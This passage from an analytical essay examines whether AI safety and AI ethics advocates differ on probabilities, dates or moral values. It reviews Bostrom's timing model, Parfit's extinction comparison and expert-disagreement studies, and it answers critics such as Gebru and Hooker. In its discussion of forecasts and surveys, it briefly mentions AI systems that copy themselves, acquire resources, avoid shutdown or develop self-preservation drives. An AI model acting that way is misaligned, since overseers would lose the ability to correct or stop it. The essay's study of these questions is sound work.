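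A better objection is that people want things for the world as well as for themselves. Bostrom argues that people's concern for others roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. But Häggström cares about generations who don't exist yet, and unborn people have no opposite concern to balance his. Kulveit made a similar point on the forum. Existing people may want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand, and a count of their healthy years includes neither wish.

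Bostrom replied that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He also said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks philosophers can usefully study that part by itself.

Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the basic model to test how much even a modest concern for later generations would matter. The commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future people. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about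 19 to 6 per cent. With the same sacrifice, every wait in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years.

This test is the most useful part of the discussion because it doesn't require accepting longtermism. If living people care even slightly about what comes after them, respecting their wishes leads to much more caution than maximising their years of life. The test also suggests that Bostrom's results are less robust than they look when he varies only the discount rate and the quality of life.

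Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, went further and compared the view to that of a sociopath who doesn't mind killing others to avoid his own death. He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. The comparison is unfair, because the view gives equal weight to billions of strangers, but his historical point is stronger. In the model, a large gamble is worthwhile whenever the possible gain to living people is large enough, and the same would have been true in 1500 if anyone had plausibly offered such a gain.

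One of the paper's defenders wrote that if potential future people get significant weight, there are so many of them that everyone now alive counts for almost nothing, which he called "a ghastly moral stance". He admitted that his case for faster development depended largely on the risk being low, but said he would reject the longtermist argument even if the risk were higher. Another commenter disputed his claim that a pause would harm the sick. This commenter argued that slowing research fails to help the people a cure would have saved but doesn't harm them, and that harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them. Anyone who accepts this distinction might support a pause even if more people would die with it than without it.

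People can also disagree about consent. Häggström argues that AI companies should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble, and he is shocked that Bostrom doesn't discuss it. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. This answers the charge that he wants experts to impose the decision, but it leaves open who should decide and what they should do if most people say no. A company that shares Häggström's estimate of the risk might still believe it is entitled to go ahead without a vote.

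Some of the other objections are factual. Several commenters thought that medical research could extend life without superintelligence, or that people could preserve their brains after death in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would make longer waits better for existing people. In the paper, he says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. Research on ageing could settle this disagreement, but step 5 still has to allow for it, because the disagreement is about the benefits of AI and not about the probability or date of a catastrophe.

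### Extinction, and disasters that leave survivors

People who agree on the probability and the date can also disagree about how bad different catastrophes would be. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the smaller war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

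In a population of 8.3 billion, the smaller war kills about 8.2 billion people, and the larger war kills another 83 million. If only people now alive count, the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as the step from the smaller war to the larger one. If future people count too, and the survivors of the smaller war would eventually rebuild, then the loss in the second step also includes everyone who would have lived afterwards. The second step is then worse, as Parfit claims, if those people together count for slightly more than 8.1 billion people now alive. This condition is easy to meet, because at today's birth rate more people than that will be born in the next 65 years.

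The comparison affects how people choose between safety projects. Suppose one project would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from an AI takeover in 2032, and another would remove a 5 per cent risk that terrorists use AI to make a pathogen that kills half of humanity in the same year. If only people now alive count, the first project saves 83 million lives in expectation and the second saves about 208 million. If future people count for ten times as much as the present population, the first project is worth about 910 million lives, while the second is still worth about 208 million if humanity recovers fully. Both are safety projects, so this disagreement divides the safety camp at least as much as it separates that camp from the ethics camp.

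Habryka argued that people care about extinction itself, even when nobody is killed. He imagined telling a politician that everyone in the world would become infertile but otherwise live happily until death, and was confident that practically any politician would call this catastrophic. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on distant generations, and often leave those generations with large debts. Both can be right, because a person can be horrified at the thought of humanity ending and still spend little to prevent it.

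A survey that one commenter cited gives Bostrom some support. When Schubert and colleagues asked people about human extinction "in the most straightforward and unqualified way", participants did not find it uniquely bad. The wording matters, since people answering a quick question may not think about the generations who would otherwise have lived. Still, the result suggests that many people who fear an AI catastrophe would rank disasters mainly by how many people they kill.

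An earlier forecast would not change anyone's answer to Parfit's question. Whether the war comes in 2030 or 2050, the smaller one would leave survivors who can rebuild and the larger one would not. If anything, a catastrophe expected soon makes the disagreement easier to see, because everyone already agrees about the value of the present lives at stake.

### Priority for the worst off

Scott Alexander's choice between ending poverty and preventing a nuclear war also shows the effect of giving some living people more weight than others. In his example, the two options tie at 100 million lives each, so any concern for future people would favour preventing the war. Extra weight for the worst off would instead favour ending poverty. If a benefit to one of the billion poor people counts double, ending their poverty is worth 200 million lives. Preventing the war is worth only 110 million, because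 the poor are a tenth of the 10 billion people it would save. The options would then tie again only if future people together counted for as much as 9 billion people now alive. Two people can therefore accept all of Alexander's probabilities and still choose differently, whether the war threatens next year or in 2050.

Poor people would also die in an extinction, so this kind of priority has limits. In the earlier comparison, a billion dollars spent on mosquito nets saves about 200,000 people, while the same money would save about 820,000 in expectation if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Suppose everyone the nets save is among the worst-off tenth of humanity, as are 82,000 of the 820,000. The nets are then the better choice if the worst off count for more than about 6.25 times as much as other people.

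If the safety programme lowered the risk by 0.03 points instead, it would save about 246,000 of the worst off, more than the nets would. No amount of extra weight for the worst off could then make the nets the better choice. So priority for the worst off can reverse the ranking only when the safety programme is not very effective. Against a highly effective programme, a critic would have to appeal to something other than the total, such as the uncertainty of the benefit or that somebody is to blame for the present harm.

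Helping the worst off first also doesn't clearly mean being cautious about AI. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them don't have time to wait. Most people in the ethics camp would draw the opposite conclusion from the same principle.

Bostrom's conclusion depends partly on who counts as worst off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. Priority goes instead to the young, who have time to wait, if the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years. Bostrom rejects this second view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger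 claim.

A third possibility is that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. This would favour a much later launch, since the old would gain little and the young would risk losing the years they could otherwise expect. Bostrom thinks the idea confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

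The weakest part of his case is the assumption that the worst off would receive the benefits. He says that which countries and people would gain most is outside the paper's scope. One commenter imagined that only about 3,000 billionaires get to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and launching would make sense only if the risk were practically zero. Another commenter feared that powerful people would use AI to dominate everyone else permanently, which could be worse for the powerless than death. Neither outcome is certain, but an advocate for the worst off has good reason to ask about both before accepting a gamble on their behalf.

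Meredith Whittaker, the critic who called existential risk a ghost story, argues that putting existential threats first implies that harm from AI doesn't matter until the most privileged are also at risk. AI systems already harm low-paid workers, Black people, women and disabled people.

One reply is that extinction would kill all these people too, so a person can fear it without giving them any less weight. This is true, as the sums above show. But neither this reply nor a shorter timeline explains why harms that fall mainly on people with little power have received less attention than a danger that threatens everyone. Comfortable people may well take notice when told that AI might soon kill them and everyone they know, but Whittaker's complaint is that they take notice only when they are threatened themselves.

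## Do experts who disagree about AI risk differ on probabilities, dates or values?

Three research projects have produced some evidence on how often experts disagree about priorities even when they agree on the probability and the date.

### Forecasters who argued for two months

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists and generalist forecasters gave very different answers. In April and May 2023 it followed up with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 22 participants in two groups: the concerned, who were all experts in a relevant field, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.

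The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how much experts disagree in general.

After two months, neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. The answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

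The calculation uses each participant's conditional forecasts, which are recorded in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published code and data. Participants estimate how likely an event is and what their forecast for 2100 would be if it did or didn't happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concerned group's forecast is 20 per cent and they give some event a 40 per cent chance. They would raise their forecast to 26 per cent if the event happened and lower it to 16 per cent if it didn't. The sceptics give the event a 20 per cent chance and would stay near zero either way. If the true chance is halfway between, at 30 per cent, the concerned group will end up at 19 per cent on average, one point closer to the sceptics. The gap shrinks in this example only because the groups disagree about how likely the event is. If they agreed, the concerned group's possible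 rises and falls would cancel out on average.

One of the main questions was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong was unsure how hard this test was meant to be. A positive result could mean that an AI can restart its own copies when somebody switches one off, or that it can break into secured computing clusters, which is much more impressive.

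Forecasts as far apart as 0.12 and 20 per cent are hard to bring together even if everyone interprets the evidence in the same way, so two months of argument without convergence doesn't show that the groups have different values. Moving from the lower forecast to the higher takes evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Evidence that is ten times as likely would raise the sceptics' forecast to about 1.2 per cent and the concerned group's to about 71 per cent. Both groups would have updated correctly, but the gap would have grown from about 20 points to 70.

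Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe would amount to nearly 10 million expected deaths among people now alive, if such a catastrophe killed everyone. By the earlier break-even calculation, a $1 billion programme would have to remove about a fiftieth of that risk to match the best global health charities. On the concerned group's estimate, it would have to remove only about 1/8,200 of the risk. The two groups could therefore easily disagree about which programmes are worth funding even if they agreed about whose lives count.

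### A thousand years instead of eighty

The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes: human extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause one of these outcomes, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter about an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period.

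The sceptics' forecast is much higher over a thousand years than for this century, which suggests that they expect the danger to arrive slowly. The extra time should have made little difference if they thought that AI was harmless by nature or that people would always be able to control it. A constant yearly risk that added up to their 30 per cent over a thousand years would put about 2.7 per cent before 2100, more than twenty times what they forecast for this century. For the concerned group, a constant risk would put about 3.9 per cent before 2100, only a fifth of their forecast. So the two groups seem to disagree about how quickly the danger will arrive, with the sceptics putting it later than a constant risk would and the concerned group much earlier.

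However, the institute asked about a broader range of outcomes as well as a longer period, and some of the agreement may come from the broader question. A sceptic may expect AI to make people miserable in 2700 and still think it will never kill everyone. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. The result supports the view that the experts disagree about speed, but does not establish it.

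A short timeline makes the weight given to future victims irrelevant only for people who believe in that timeline. The weight still matters to a sceptic who expects the danger in several centuries. If she counts its unborn victims fully, she has some reason to work on AI risk today, provided that the work would still help them. If she discounts later harms at 3 per cent a year, a harm 500 years away counts for less than a millionth of the same harm now, and she can ignore it.

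The forecasts were made in 2023, and part of the period they cover has already passed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the original report. The institute's later surveys use larger panels and add forecasts of when AGI will arrive, such as the 2050 median described earlier, and of disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity. In one survey, respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, so anyone who expected even less than the slow scenario would have looked less sceptical than they were. These surveys show how far expectations differ, but not how much the forecasters value the lives of future people.

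### When people want AGI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks at the beliefs behind the forecasts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents said how well they knew various technical concepts, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and when they thought people should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

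Respondents fell into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved system, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between how seriously people took the risk and when they wanted AGI. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that we can always turn AI off, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. But the date when people want AGI can differ from the date when they expect it. Someone may expect it in 2028 and want it in 2100. The correlation may simply mean that people who fear a technology would like it to come later.

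The closest thing to a date forecast in Field's survey was the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which about 42 per cent of respondents agreed with. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. The statement combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, so two people who both expect AGI in 2045 could answer it differently. Although the paper's title mentions "P(doom)", Field reports agreement with statements, not numerical probabilities.

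Only one statement was about whose interests count, and it concerned machines. Some 57 per cent agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Field reports that this belief was only minimally correlated with the others and was shared across professions, which is weak evidence that views about moral status and views about risk can vary separately. The professions did not fully agree, though, since safety researchers averaged 4.29 and academics 3.29. A person's view of AI welfare also does not show how she weighs a poor person against a rich one, or a child born in 2090 against a child alive now.

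Field also tested whether reading changes minds. He randomly gave each respondent one of four texts:

- an account of the problem of aligning AI with human aims, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- an older warning about other technologies, by Bill Joy
- a vivid near-future scenario, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a magazine article that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison

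Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect. Field takes this result as support for his view that experts hold coherent and distinct worldviews. A simpler explanation is that the excerpts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each text. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

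He also suggests that sceptics may not know the research. When asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown, 63 per cent of respondents had either never heard of it or only heard of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the risk, but the correlation of -0.23 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Worry may also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

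The groups are also small. The reported shares of academics, industry staff and safety researchers are consistent with a total of 86 people, which would include about eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had been in the same Cambridge fellowship, whose organisers supported the survey. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

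### What podcast guests argue about

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), the largest attempt to separate facts from values, used long podcast interviews rather than a questionnaire. It analysed 463 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which often features AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third model reconciled their versions. The premises could be claims about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements.

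In the version revised in 2026, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person. They found conflicting premises in 7,477 pairs and then looked for the root disagreement, meaning one that does not depend on any other. They identified it by checking whether the remaining conflicts would disappear if the speakers settled it.

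| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in these arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.7% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Evaluations were at the root of disagreements less often than their share of the premises would predict. This was also true in arguments about AI and jobs, where they fell about nine percentage points short. Forecasts were at the root of existential-risk disagreements more than twice as often as expected.

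Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at practically zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99 per cent. LeCun's estimate is low because he expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can add safeguards as they go. He also thinks good AI systems could fight rogue ones, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and says that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two men don't disagree about values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

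The catalogue of arguments about existential risk also shows how often optimists relied on dates, probabilities or present harms.

| What the optimist argues | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| AGI is far off, or its date is too uncertain, for the risk to be urgent | 2 |
| Nobody can validly give a probability for AI doom | 2 |
| The real risk is that AI makes social and economic harms worse | 4 |
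| Fear of doom leads to bad regulation and crowds out real concerns | 4 |

So 12 chains are mainly about the date, 2 about whether anyone can give a probability at all, and 8 about present harms or distraction from them. The optimists' side of the catalogue has 101 entries, more than the number of optimistic conclusions, so some chains are presumably counted more than once. The largest group, 29 entries, is about whether people can design AI's motives and keep control of it. Those arguments are also about probability in a broad sense, because each gives a reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

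Dates and values are hard to separate even in these short arguments. The argument from a distant date also includes a claim about tractability, that people living centuries from now will be better placed to act, and a claim about priorities, that present ethical concerns deserve attention in the meantime. Likewise, those who point to social and economic harms describe them as concrete and near-term, and call catastrophe speculative or far away. An earlier date would weaken both arguments, but parts of each would still apply.

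### How the method leaves values out

The low share of evaluations supports step 5 of the short-timelines argument, but Truong and colleagues' method would probably have produced a low share anyway. People rarely state their moral premises, and in the first version of the analysis more than 90 per cent of them were implicit and were supplied by the language models. For Yampolskiy, for example, the models added that it is bad for humanity to be destroyed, which practically everyone accepts. They could not recover how bad a speaker thinks that is, or how he would compare it with other harms, unless he had said so. Two people could share every moral premise in the table and still give very different weights to future people or to the worst off.

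Another problem is that the analysis counts two conclusions as disagreeing only if one person could not consistently hold both, which excludes differences of emphasis. Someone can consistently believe that biased hiring software needs urgent action and that AI may kill everyone by 2035. The analysis would therefore leave out two speakers who each made one of these claims, even if they argued bitterly about funding.

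One pair in the debate about jobs shows how this happens. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The economist Paul Krugman argued that current automation is not a different kind of threat from earlier shifts. The models first classified these conclusions as incompatible but then found no conflict between the premises, because Ng was talking about which problems deserve attention and Krugman about how fast jobs are disappearing. The analysis of types leaves such pairs out. That is reasonable for a study of factual disagreement, but it excludes disputes about priorities, which is what the AI ethics and AI safety camps are said to disagree about.

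The labels for root disagreements may also be biased towards beliefs about cause and effect. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work by Koçak and others in which language models diagnosed conflicts nearly as well as people did but attributed too many of them to such beliefs. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. But they compared the chains with summaries written by language models, so their approval doesn't show that the labels are right.

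### Who is missing

None of the three projects identifies anyone as a member of the AI ethics camp, so it is impossible to say how many took part. The adversarial collaboration brought in forecasters and domain experts and sorted people by how concerned they were about AI. Field's respondents could describe themselves as academics, industry staff or safety researchers, but he offered no category for AI ethics. Truong and colleagues classified podcast guests by profession, also without an AI ethics category. About 88 per cent of the speakers were men.

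Some people with views similar to those of the safety camp's best-known critics did take part. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another named slow structural harms such as rising inequality. In Truong and colleagues' analysis, a speaker who worries about AI's social harms but thinks extinction implausible counts as an optimist about existential risk, alongside people who expect AI to protect humanity from itself. These samples are no substitute for the case the best-known critics have made elsewhere in their own words.

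The studies also don't measure probability, date and moral weight in the same people.

| Study | Probability | Date | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | By 2100, and a broader risk over 1,000 years | Only through the choice of period | None reported |
| Field | Only agreement with statements | When people want AGI, and whether it is too far away to worry about | Only whether AI systems have a welfare that matters |
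| Truong and colleagues | Only if the speaker brought it up | Only if the speaker brought it up | Broad evaluations, mostly supplied by the models |

### Do beliefs about dates depend on values?

Probability, date and moral weight are separate factors in the sum of expected harm, but in real people they may be connected.

People may want something first and then find reasons for it. Someone who would like AGI soon has a motive to think it safe, and someone who has spent a career on biased algorithms has a motive to think that extinction is a fantasy. Several podcast guests accuse their opponents of this. In six of the pessimistic chains, complacency and motivated thinking delay safety work, and in one optimistic chain, fear of AI comes from the status anxiety of clever men. In the revised analysis, speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic. Motivated thinking could explain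 this, but so could people who build AI knowing more about it, or people who fear AI avoiding jobs in industry.

Beliefs may equally shape priorities, as they did for the opponents Toner recalled, who put present harms first because they saw no sign of very advanced AI in the next few decades. Truong and colleagues' figures give this some support. Evaluations make up 16 per cent of conflicts between existential-risk arguments but only 11 per cent of the roots, so the models often classed a clash of values as one that would disappear if the speakers settled an earlier question. But the order of premises in an argument need not match the order in which the speaker came to believe them. Someone who chose her conclusion first will still start with the facts when she explains it. Truong and colleagues make no claim about where speakers' differences come from.

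Values can also influence beliefs without any wishful thinking, because they influence what people read and whom they meet. Someone who wants to help the worst off first will probably study discrimination or working conditions and meet few people who have spent years on instrumental convergence. A safety researcher may know equally little about how welfare agencies use software. Both could weigh the evidence they see fairly and still reach different probabilities. Field's findings on familiarity fit this explanation, as does Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that the two literatures have almost no contact with each other.

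Field assigned the texts at random, so his experiment could have shown whether people's beliefs about AI risk influence when they want AGI, or the reverse. If a text had made people more worried and they had then wanted AGI to arrive later, the change in belief would probably have caused the change in preference. But the texts hardly changed anyone's beliefs, so the experiment could not settle the question.

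Researchers could run a better test by recruiting from both camps, perhaps from the conferences whose papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared. They would ask each person how likely a catastrophe is by 2035 and by 2100, how many deaths in 2100 are as bad as one death today, and how much more a benefit counts when it goes to someone badly off. Each person would then divide a fixed budget between present harms and catastrophic risk, first using their own forecast and then using one that everyone had to accept. If step 3 is right, people who put present harms first will give less weight to deaths in 2100. If step 5 is right, the two camps will divide the money in the same way when the shared forecast puts the catastrophe within ten years.

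## Why do critics of extinction warnings say that probabilities are not the issue?

In essays and interviews, the best-known critics of extinction warnings rarely cite giving future people less weight as a reason for their criticism, though step 3 of the short-timelines argument implies that they would. Some think the forecast is false. Others object to who gains from the warnings, whose expertise the warnings promote, or how they affect safety work, and much of what these critics say would still apply if the forecast were true.

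One way to separate these objections is to ask which would remain if a critic accepted a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate. That chance amounts to about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Any objections that remain are not about the probability or the date.

### Do the critics count future people for less?

AlgorithmWatch is a European group that investigates the effects of automated decisions. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts longtermism's claim that "future individuals matter" and that we should take steps to leave them a decent world, but rejects the calculations that usually come with longtermism.

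Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. In an interview that Duran published as *The REAL danger of AI* (2026), she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who are not yet born, so Gebru's example suggests that she thinks those people matter. She may care less than Musk about the difference between extinction and a disaster with survivors, but one remembered conversation is weak evidence of that.

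Other critics do object that the danger is distant, but distance can matter even if future victims count as much as present ones. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, warns against focusing on extinction "in the distant future". It argues that the unknowns grow exponentially as forecasts reach further ahead, until planning around them becomes impractical. This objection is about what people can know, so much of it would no longer apply if the danger were due within ten years.

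Some critics have also placed the danger much further in the future than the safety camp does. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) wrote that the idea of safety behind that year's British AI summit concerned "a future hundreds of years from now". AI researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Descriptions like Ahmed's make the dispute sound more like a choice between generations than it was.

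*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article about AI and the global South, contains the passage closest to step 3. It criticises wealthy parties in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article is mainly concerned with how much weight different living people are given, which shorter AI timelines do not change. It goes on to ask whose livelihood is at stake and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, though the quotation on its own could mean that future suffering counts for less.

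These critics are prominent, and a survey of ordinary AI ethics researchers might find more people who discount the future. But step 3 is mostly wrong as a description of the public critics.

### Is the forecast credible?

Gebru rejects the forecast. She says she keeps telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist", and that those who ask how she knows are asking the wrong person. She thinks the people who predict such a machine should have to provide the evidence.

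Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google and co-founded Adaption, told NDTV in September 2026 that extinction "isn't a credible risk". She does take seriously the risks of misinformation and of letting AI agents use people's bank accounts. As an earlier false alarm, she cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that she says Sam Altman thought too dangerous to release and that now seems quaint. Although a false alarm is a reason to trust the next warning less, GPT-2's harmlessness is little evidence about the systems of 2026, because it was too weak to cause a disaster whether or not people were right about stronger models.

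The philosopher Huw Price would put the burden of proof on Gebru and Hooker. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests using the limit from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. A 10 per cent risk is a million times higher than that rate.

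On this standard, a critic who wants people to ignore the danger has to be almost certain that it doesn't exist. Showing that the evidence for it is poor isn't enough. The standard seems right for deciding whether anyone should look into a risk, but a risk can pass Price's test and still deserve only a small budget. For example, a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction amounts to about 830 expected deaths among people now alive. At $5,000 a life, good charities could save that many people for about $4 million.

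Price also considers the objection that his rule would let anyone forbid anything by claiming a tiny chance of a vast disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny. But Gebru and Hooker reject those claims, so his answer will persuade only people who already find the forecasts somewhat credible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised doubts about the technology itself, arguing that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and that the need for observation and experiment limits what it can know. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass humans. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence is a meaningless idea. But it doesn't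 include a date, and a machine can be cleverer than people without killing them. An estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years also depends on premises about how fast AI will improve and whether people can control it.

If Hooker accepted the 10 per cent figure, she would have to drop her claim that extinction is not credible, and probably her judgement of what deserves most attention. But she has two other objections to a slowdown that are not about the size or date of the danger. The first is about fairness. A few large companies would dictate the pace of a slowdown, and she says none of them can claim to be the only one responsible enough to keep going. The second is a factual objection about whether a slowdown would work. She thinks it would be largely cosmetic, because capable models are already in people's hands.

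People who reject the forecast can still want to restrain the companies. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport advocates intervention partly because Anthropic employees seemed willing to risk a disaster they believed in, which he can find alarming without sharing their belief.

### Who gains from the warnings?

Gebru thinks the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both carry the "coded message" that AI will save us if the right people control it and destroy us if they don't. She connects this message with AI companies' planned stock market listings and the defence contracts they want, and thinks it also helps them avoid the law. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that two days after technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, Gebru said they were lobbying for "self-policing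 and self-regulation" to avoid being held liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Part of her argument is about language. She told The Markup in an earlier interview that calling language models intelligent makes them seem human and lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". If a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, people who think of it as an agent may ask why it did that, instead of asking why the company sold a product in that state.

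The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar charge. She told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In her view, companies tell the public to worry about a machine that destroys humanity and to ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

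There are reasons to doubt that the warnings are a sales strategy. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings encourage politicians to call for hearings and for pauses on data centres, just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations. Many people in Silicon Valley also seem to believe what they say. And not everyone in the industry warns of extinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the essay calling the risk an illusion.

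Gebru's explanation also fits opposite outcomes. She says companies were talking more about catastrophe ahead of their stock market listings, and that they now use it as an excuse not to list. Both could be true at different times. But if the same motive explains both listing and not listing, almost nothing a company does could count against the explanation.

Self-interest is a harder explanation to apply to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said on the public broadcaster TPT that Coxon had left the company and so did not necessarily stand to gain from new regulation. Big Technology replies in effect that whistleblowers can gain in other ways, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose AI.

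Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on people's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Gebru's and Bender's attacks do bear on it, because a warning is weak evidence if the speaker would have given it even if there were no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real. A company would warn her 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises her estimate only to about 1.5 per cent. If an employee would resign in protest 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 5 per cent of the time if it weren't, his resignation would raise her estimate to about 9 per cent.

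A selfish motive can make a warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. The critics still need an independent reason to think the probability was low to begin with. The resignation may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Ramkumar described a community that is very focused on catastrophe, and said that many of its members happen to work at Anthropic. If those members persuaded one another, their warnings are not independent evidence.

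If Bender accepted the 10 per cent, she could no longer call the companies' claims of power unsubstantiated. The complaint about self-regulation would become stronger, though, since nobody should want a firm to judge the safety of its own product when that product has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Gebru would need to ask for more than the enforcement of existing liability law, because extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Loi and colleagues note that companies have no financial reason to fear extinction, since profits would no longer matter. Rules that apply before a company builds or releases a system would address this problem, and many people in the safety camp want those too.

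### Who counts as an expert, and what gets regulated?

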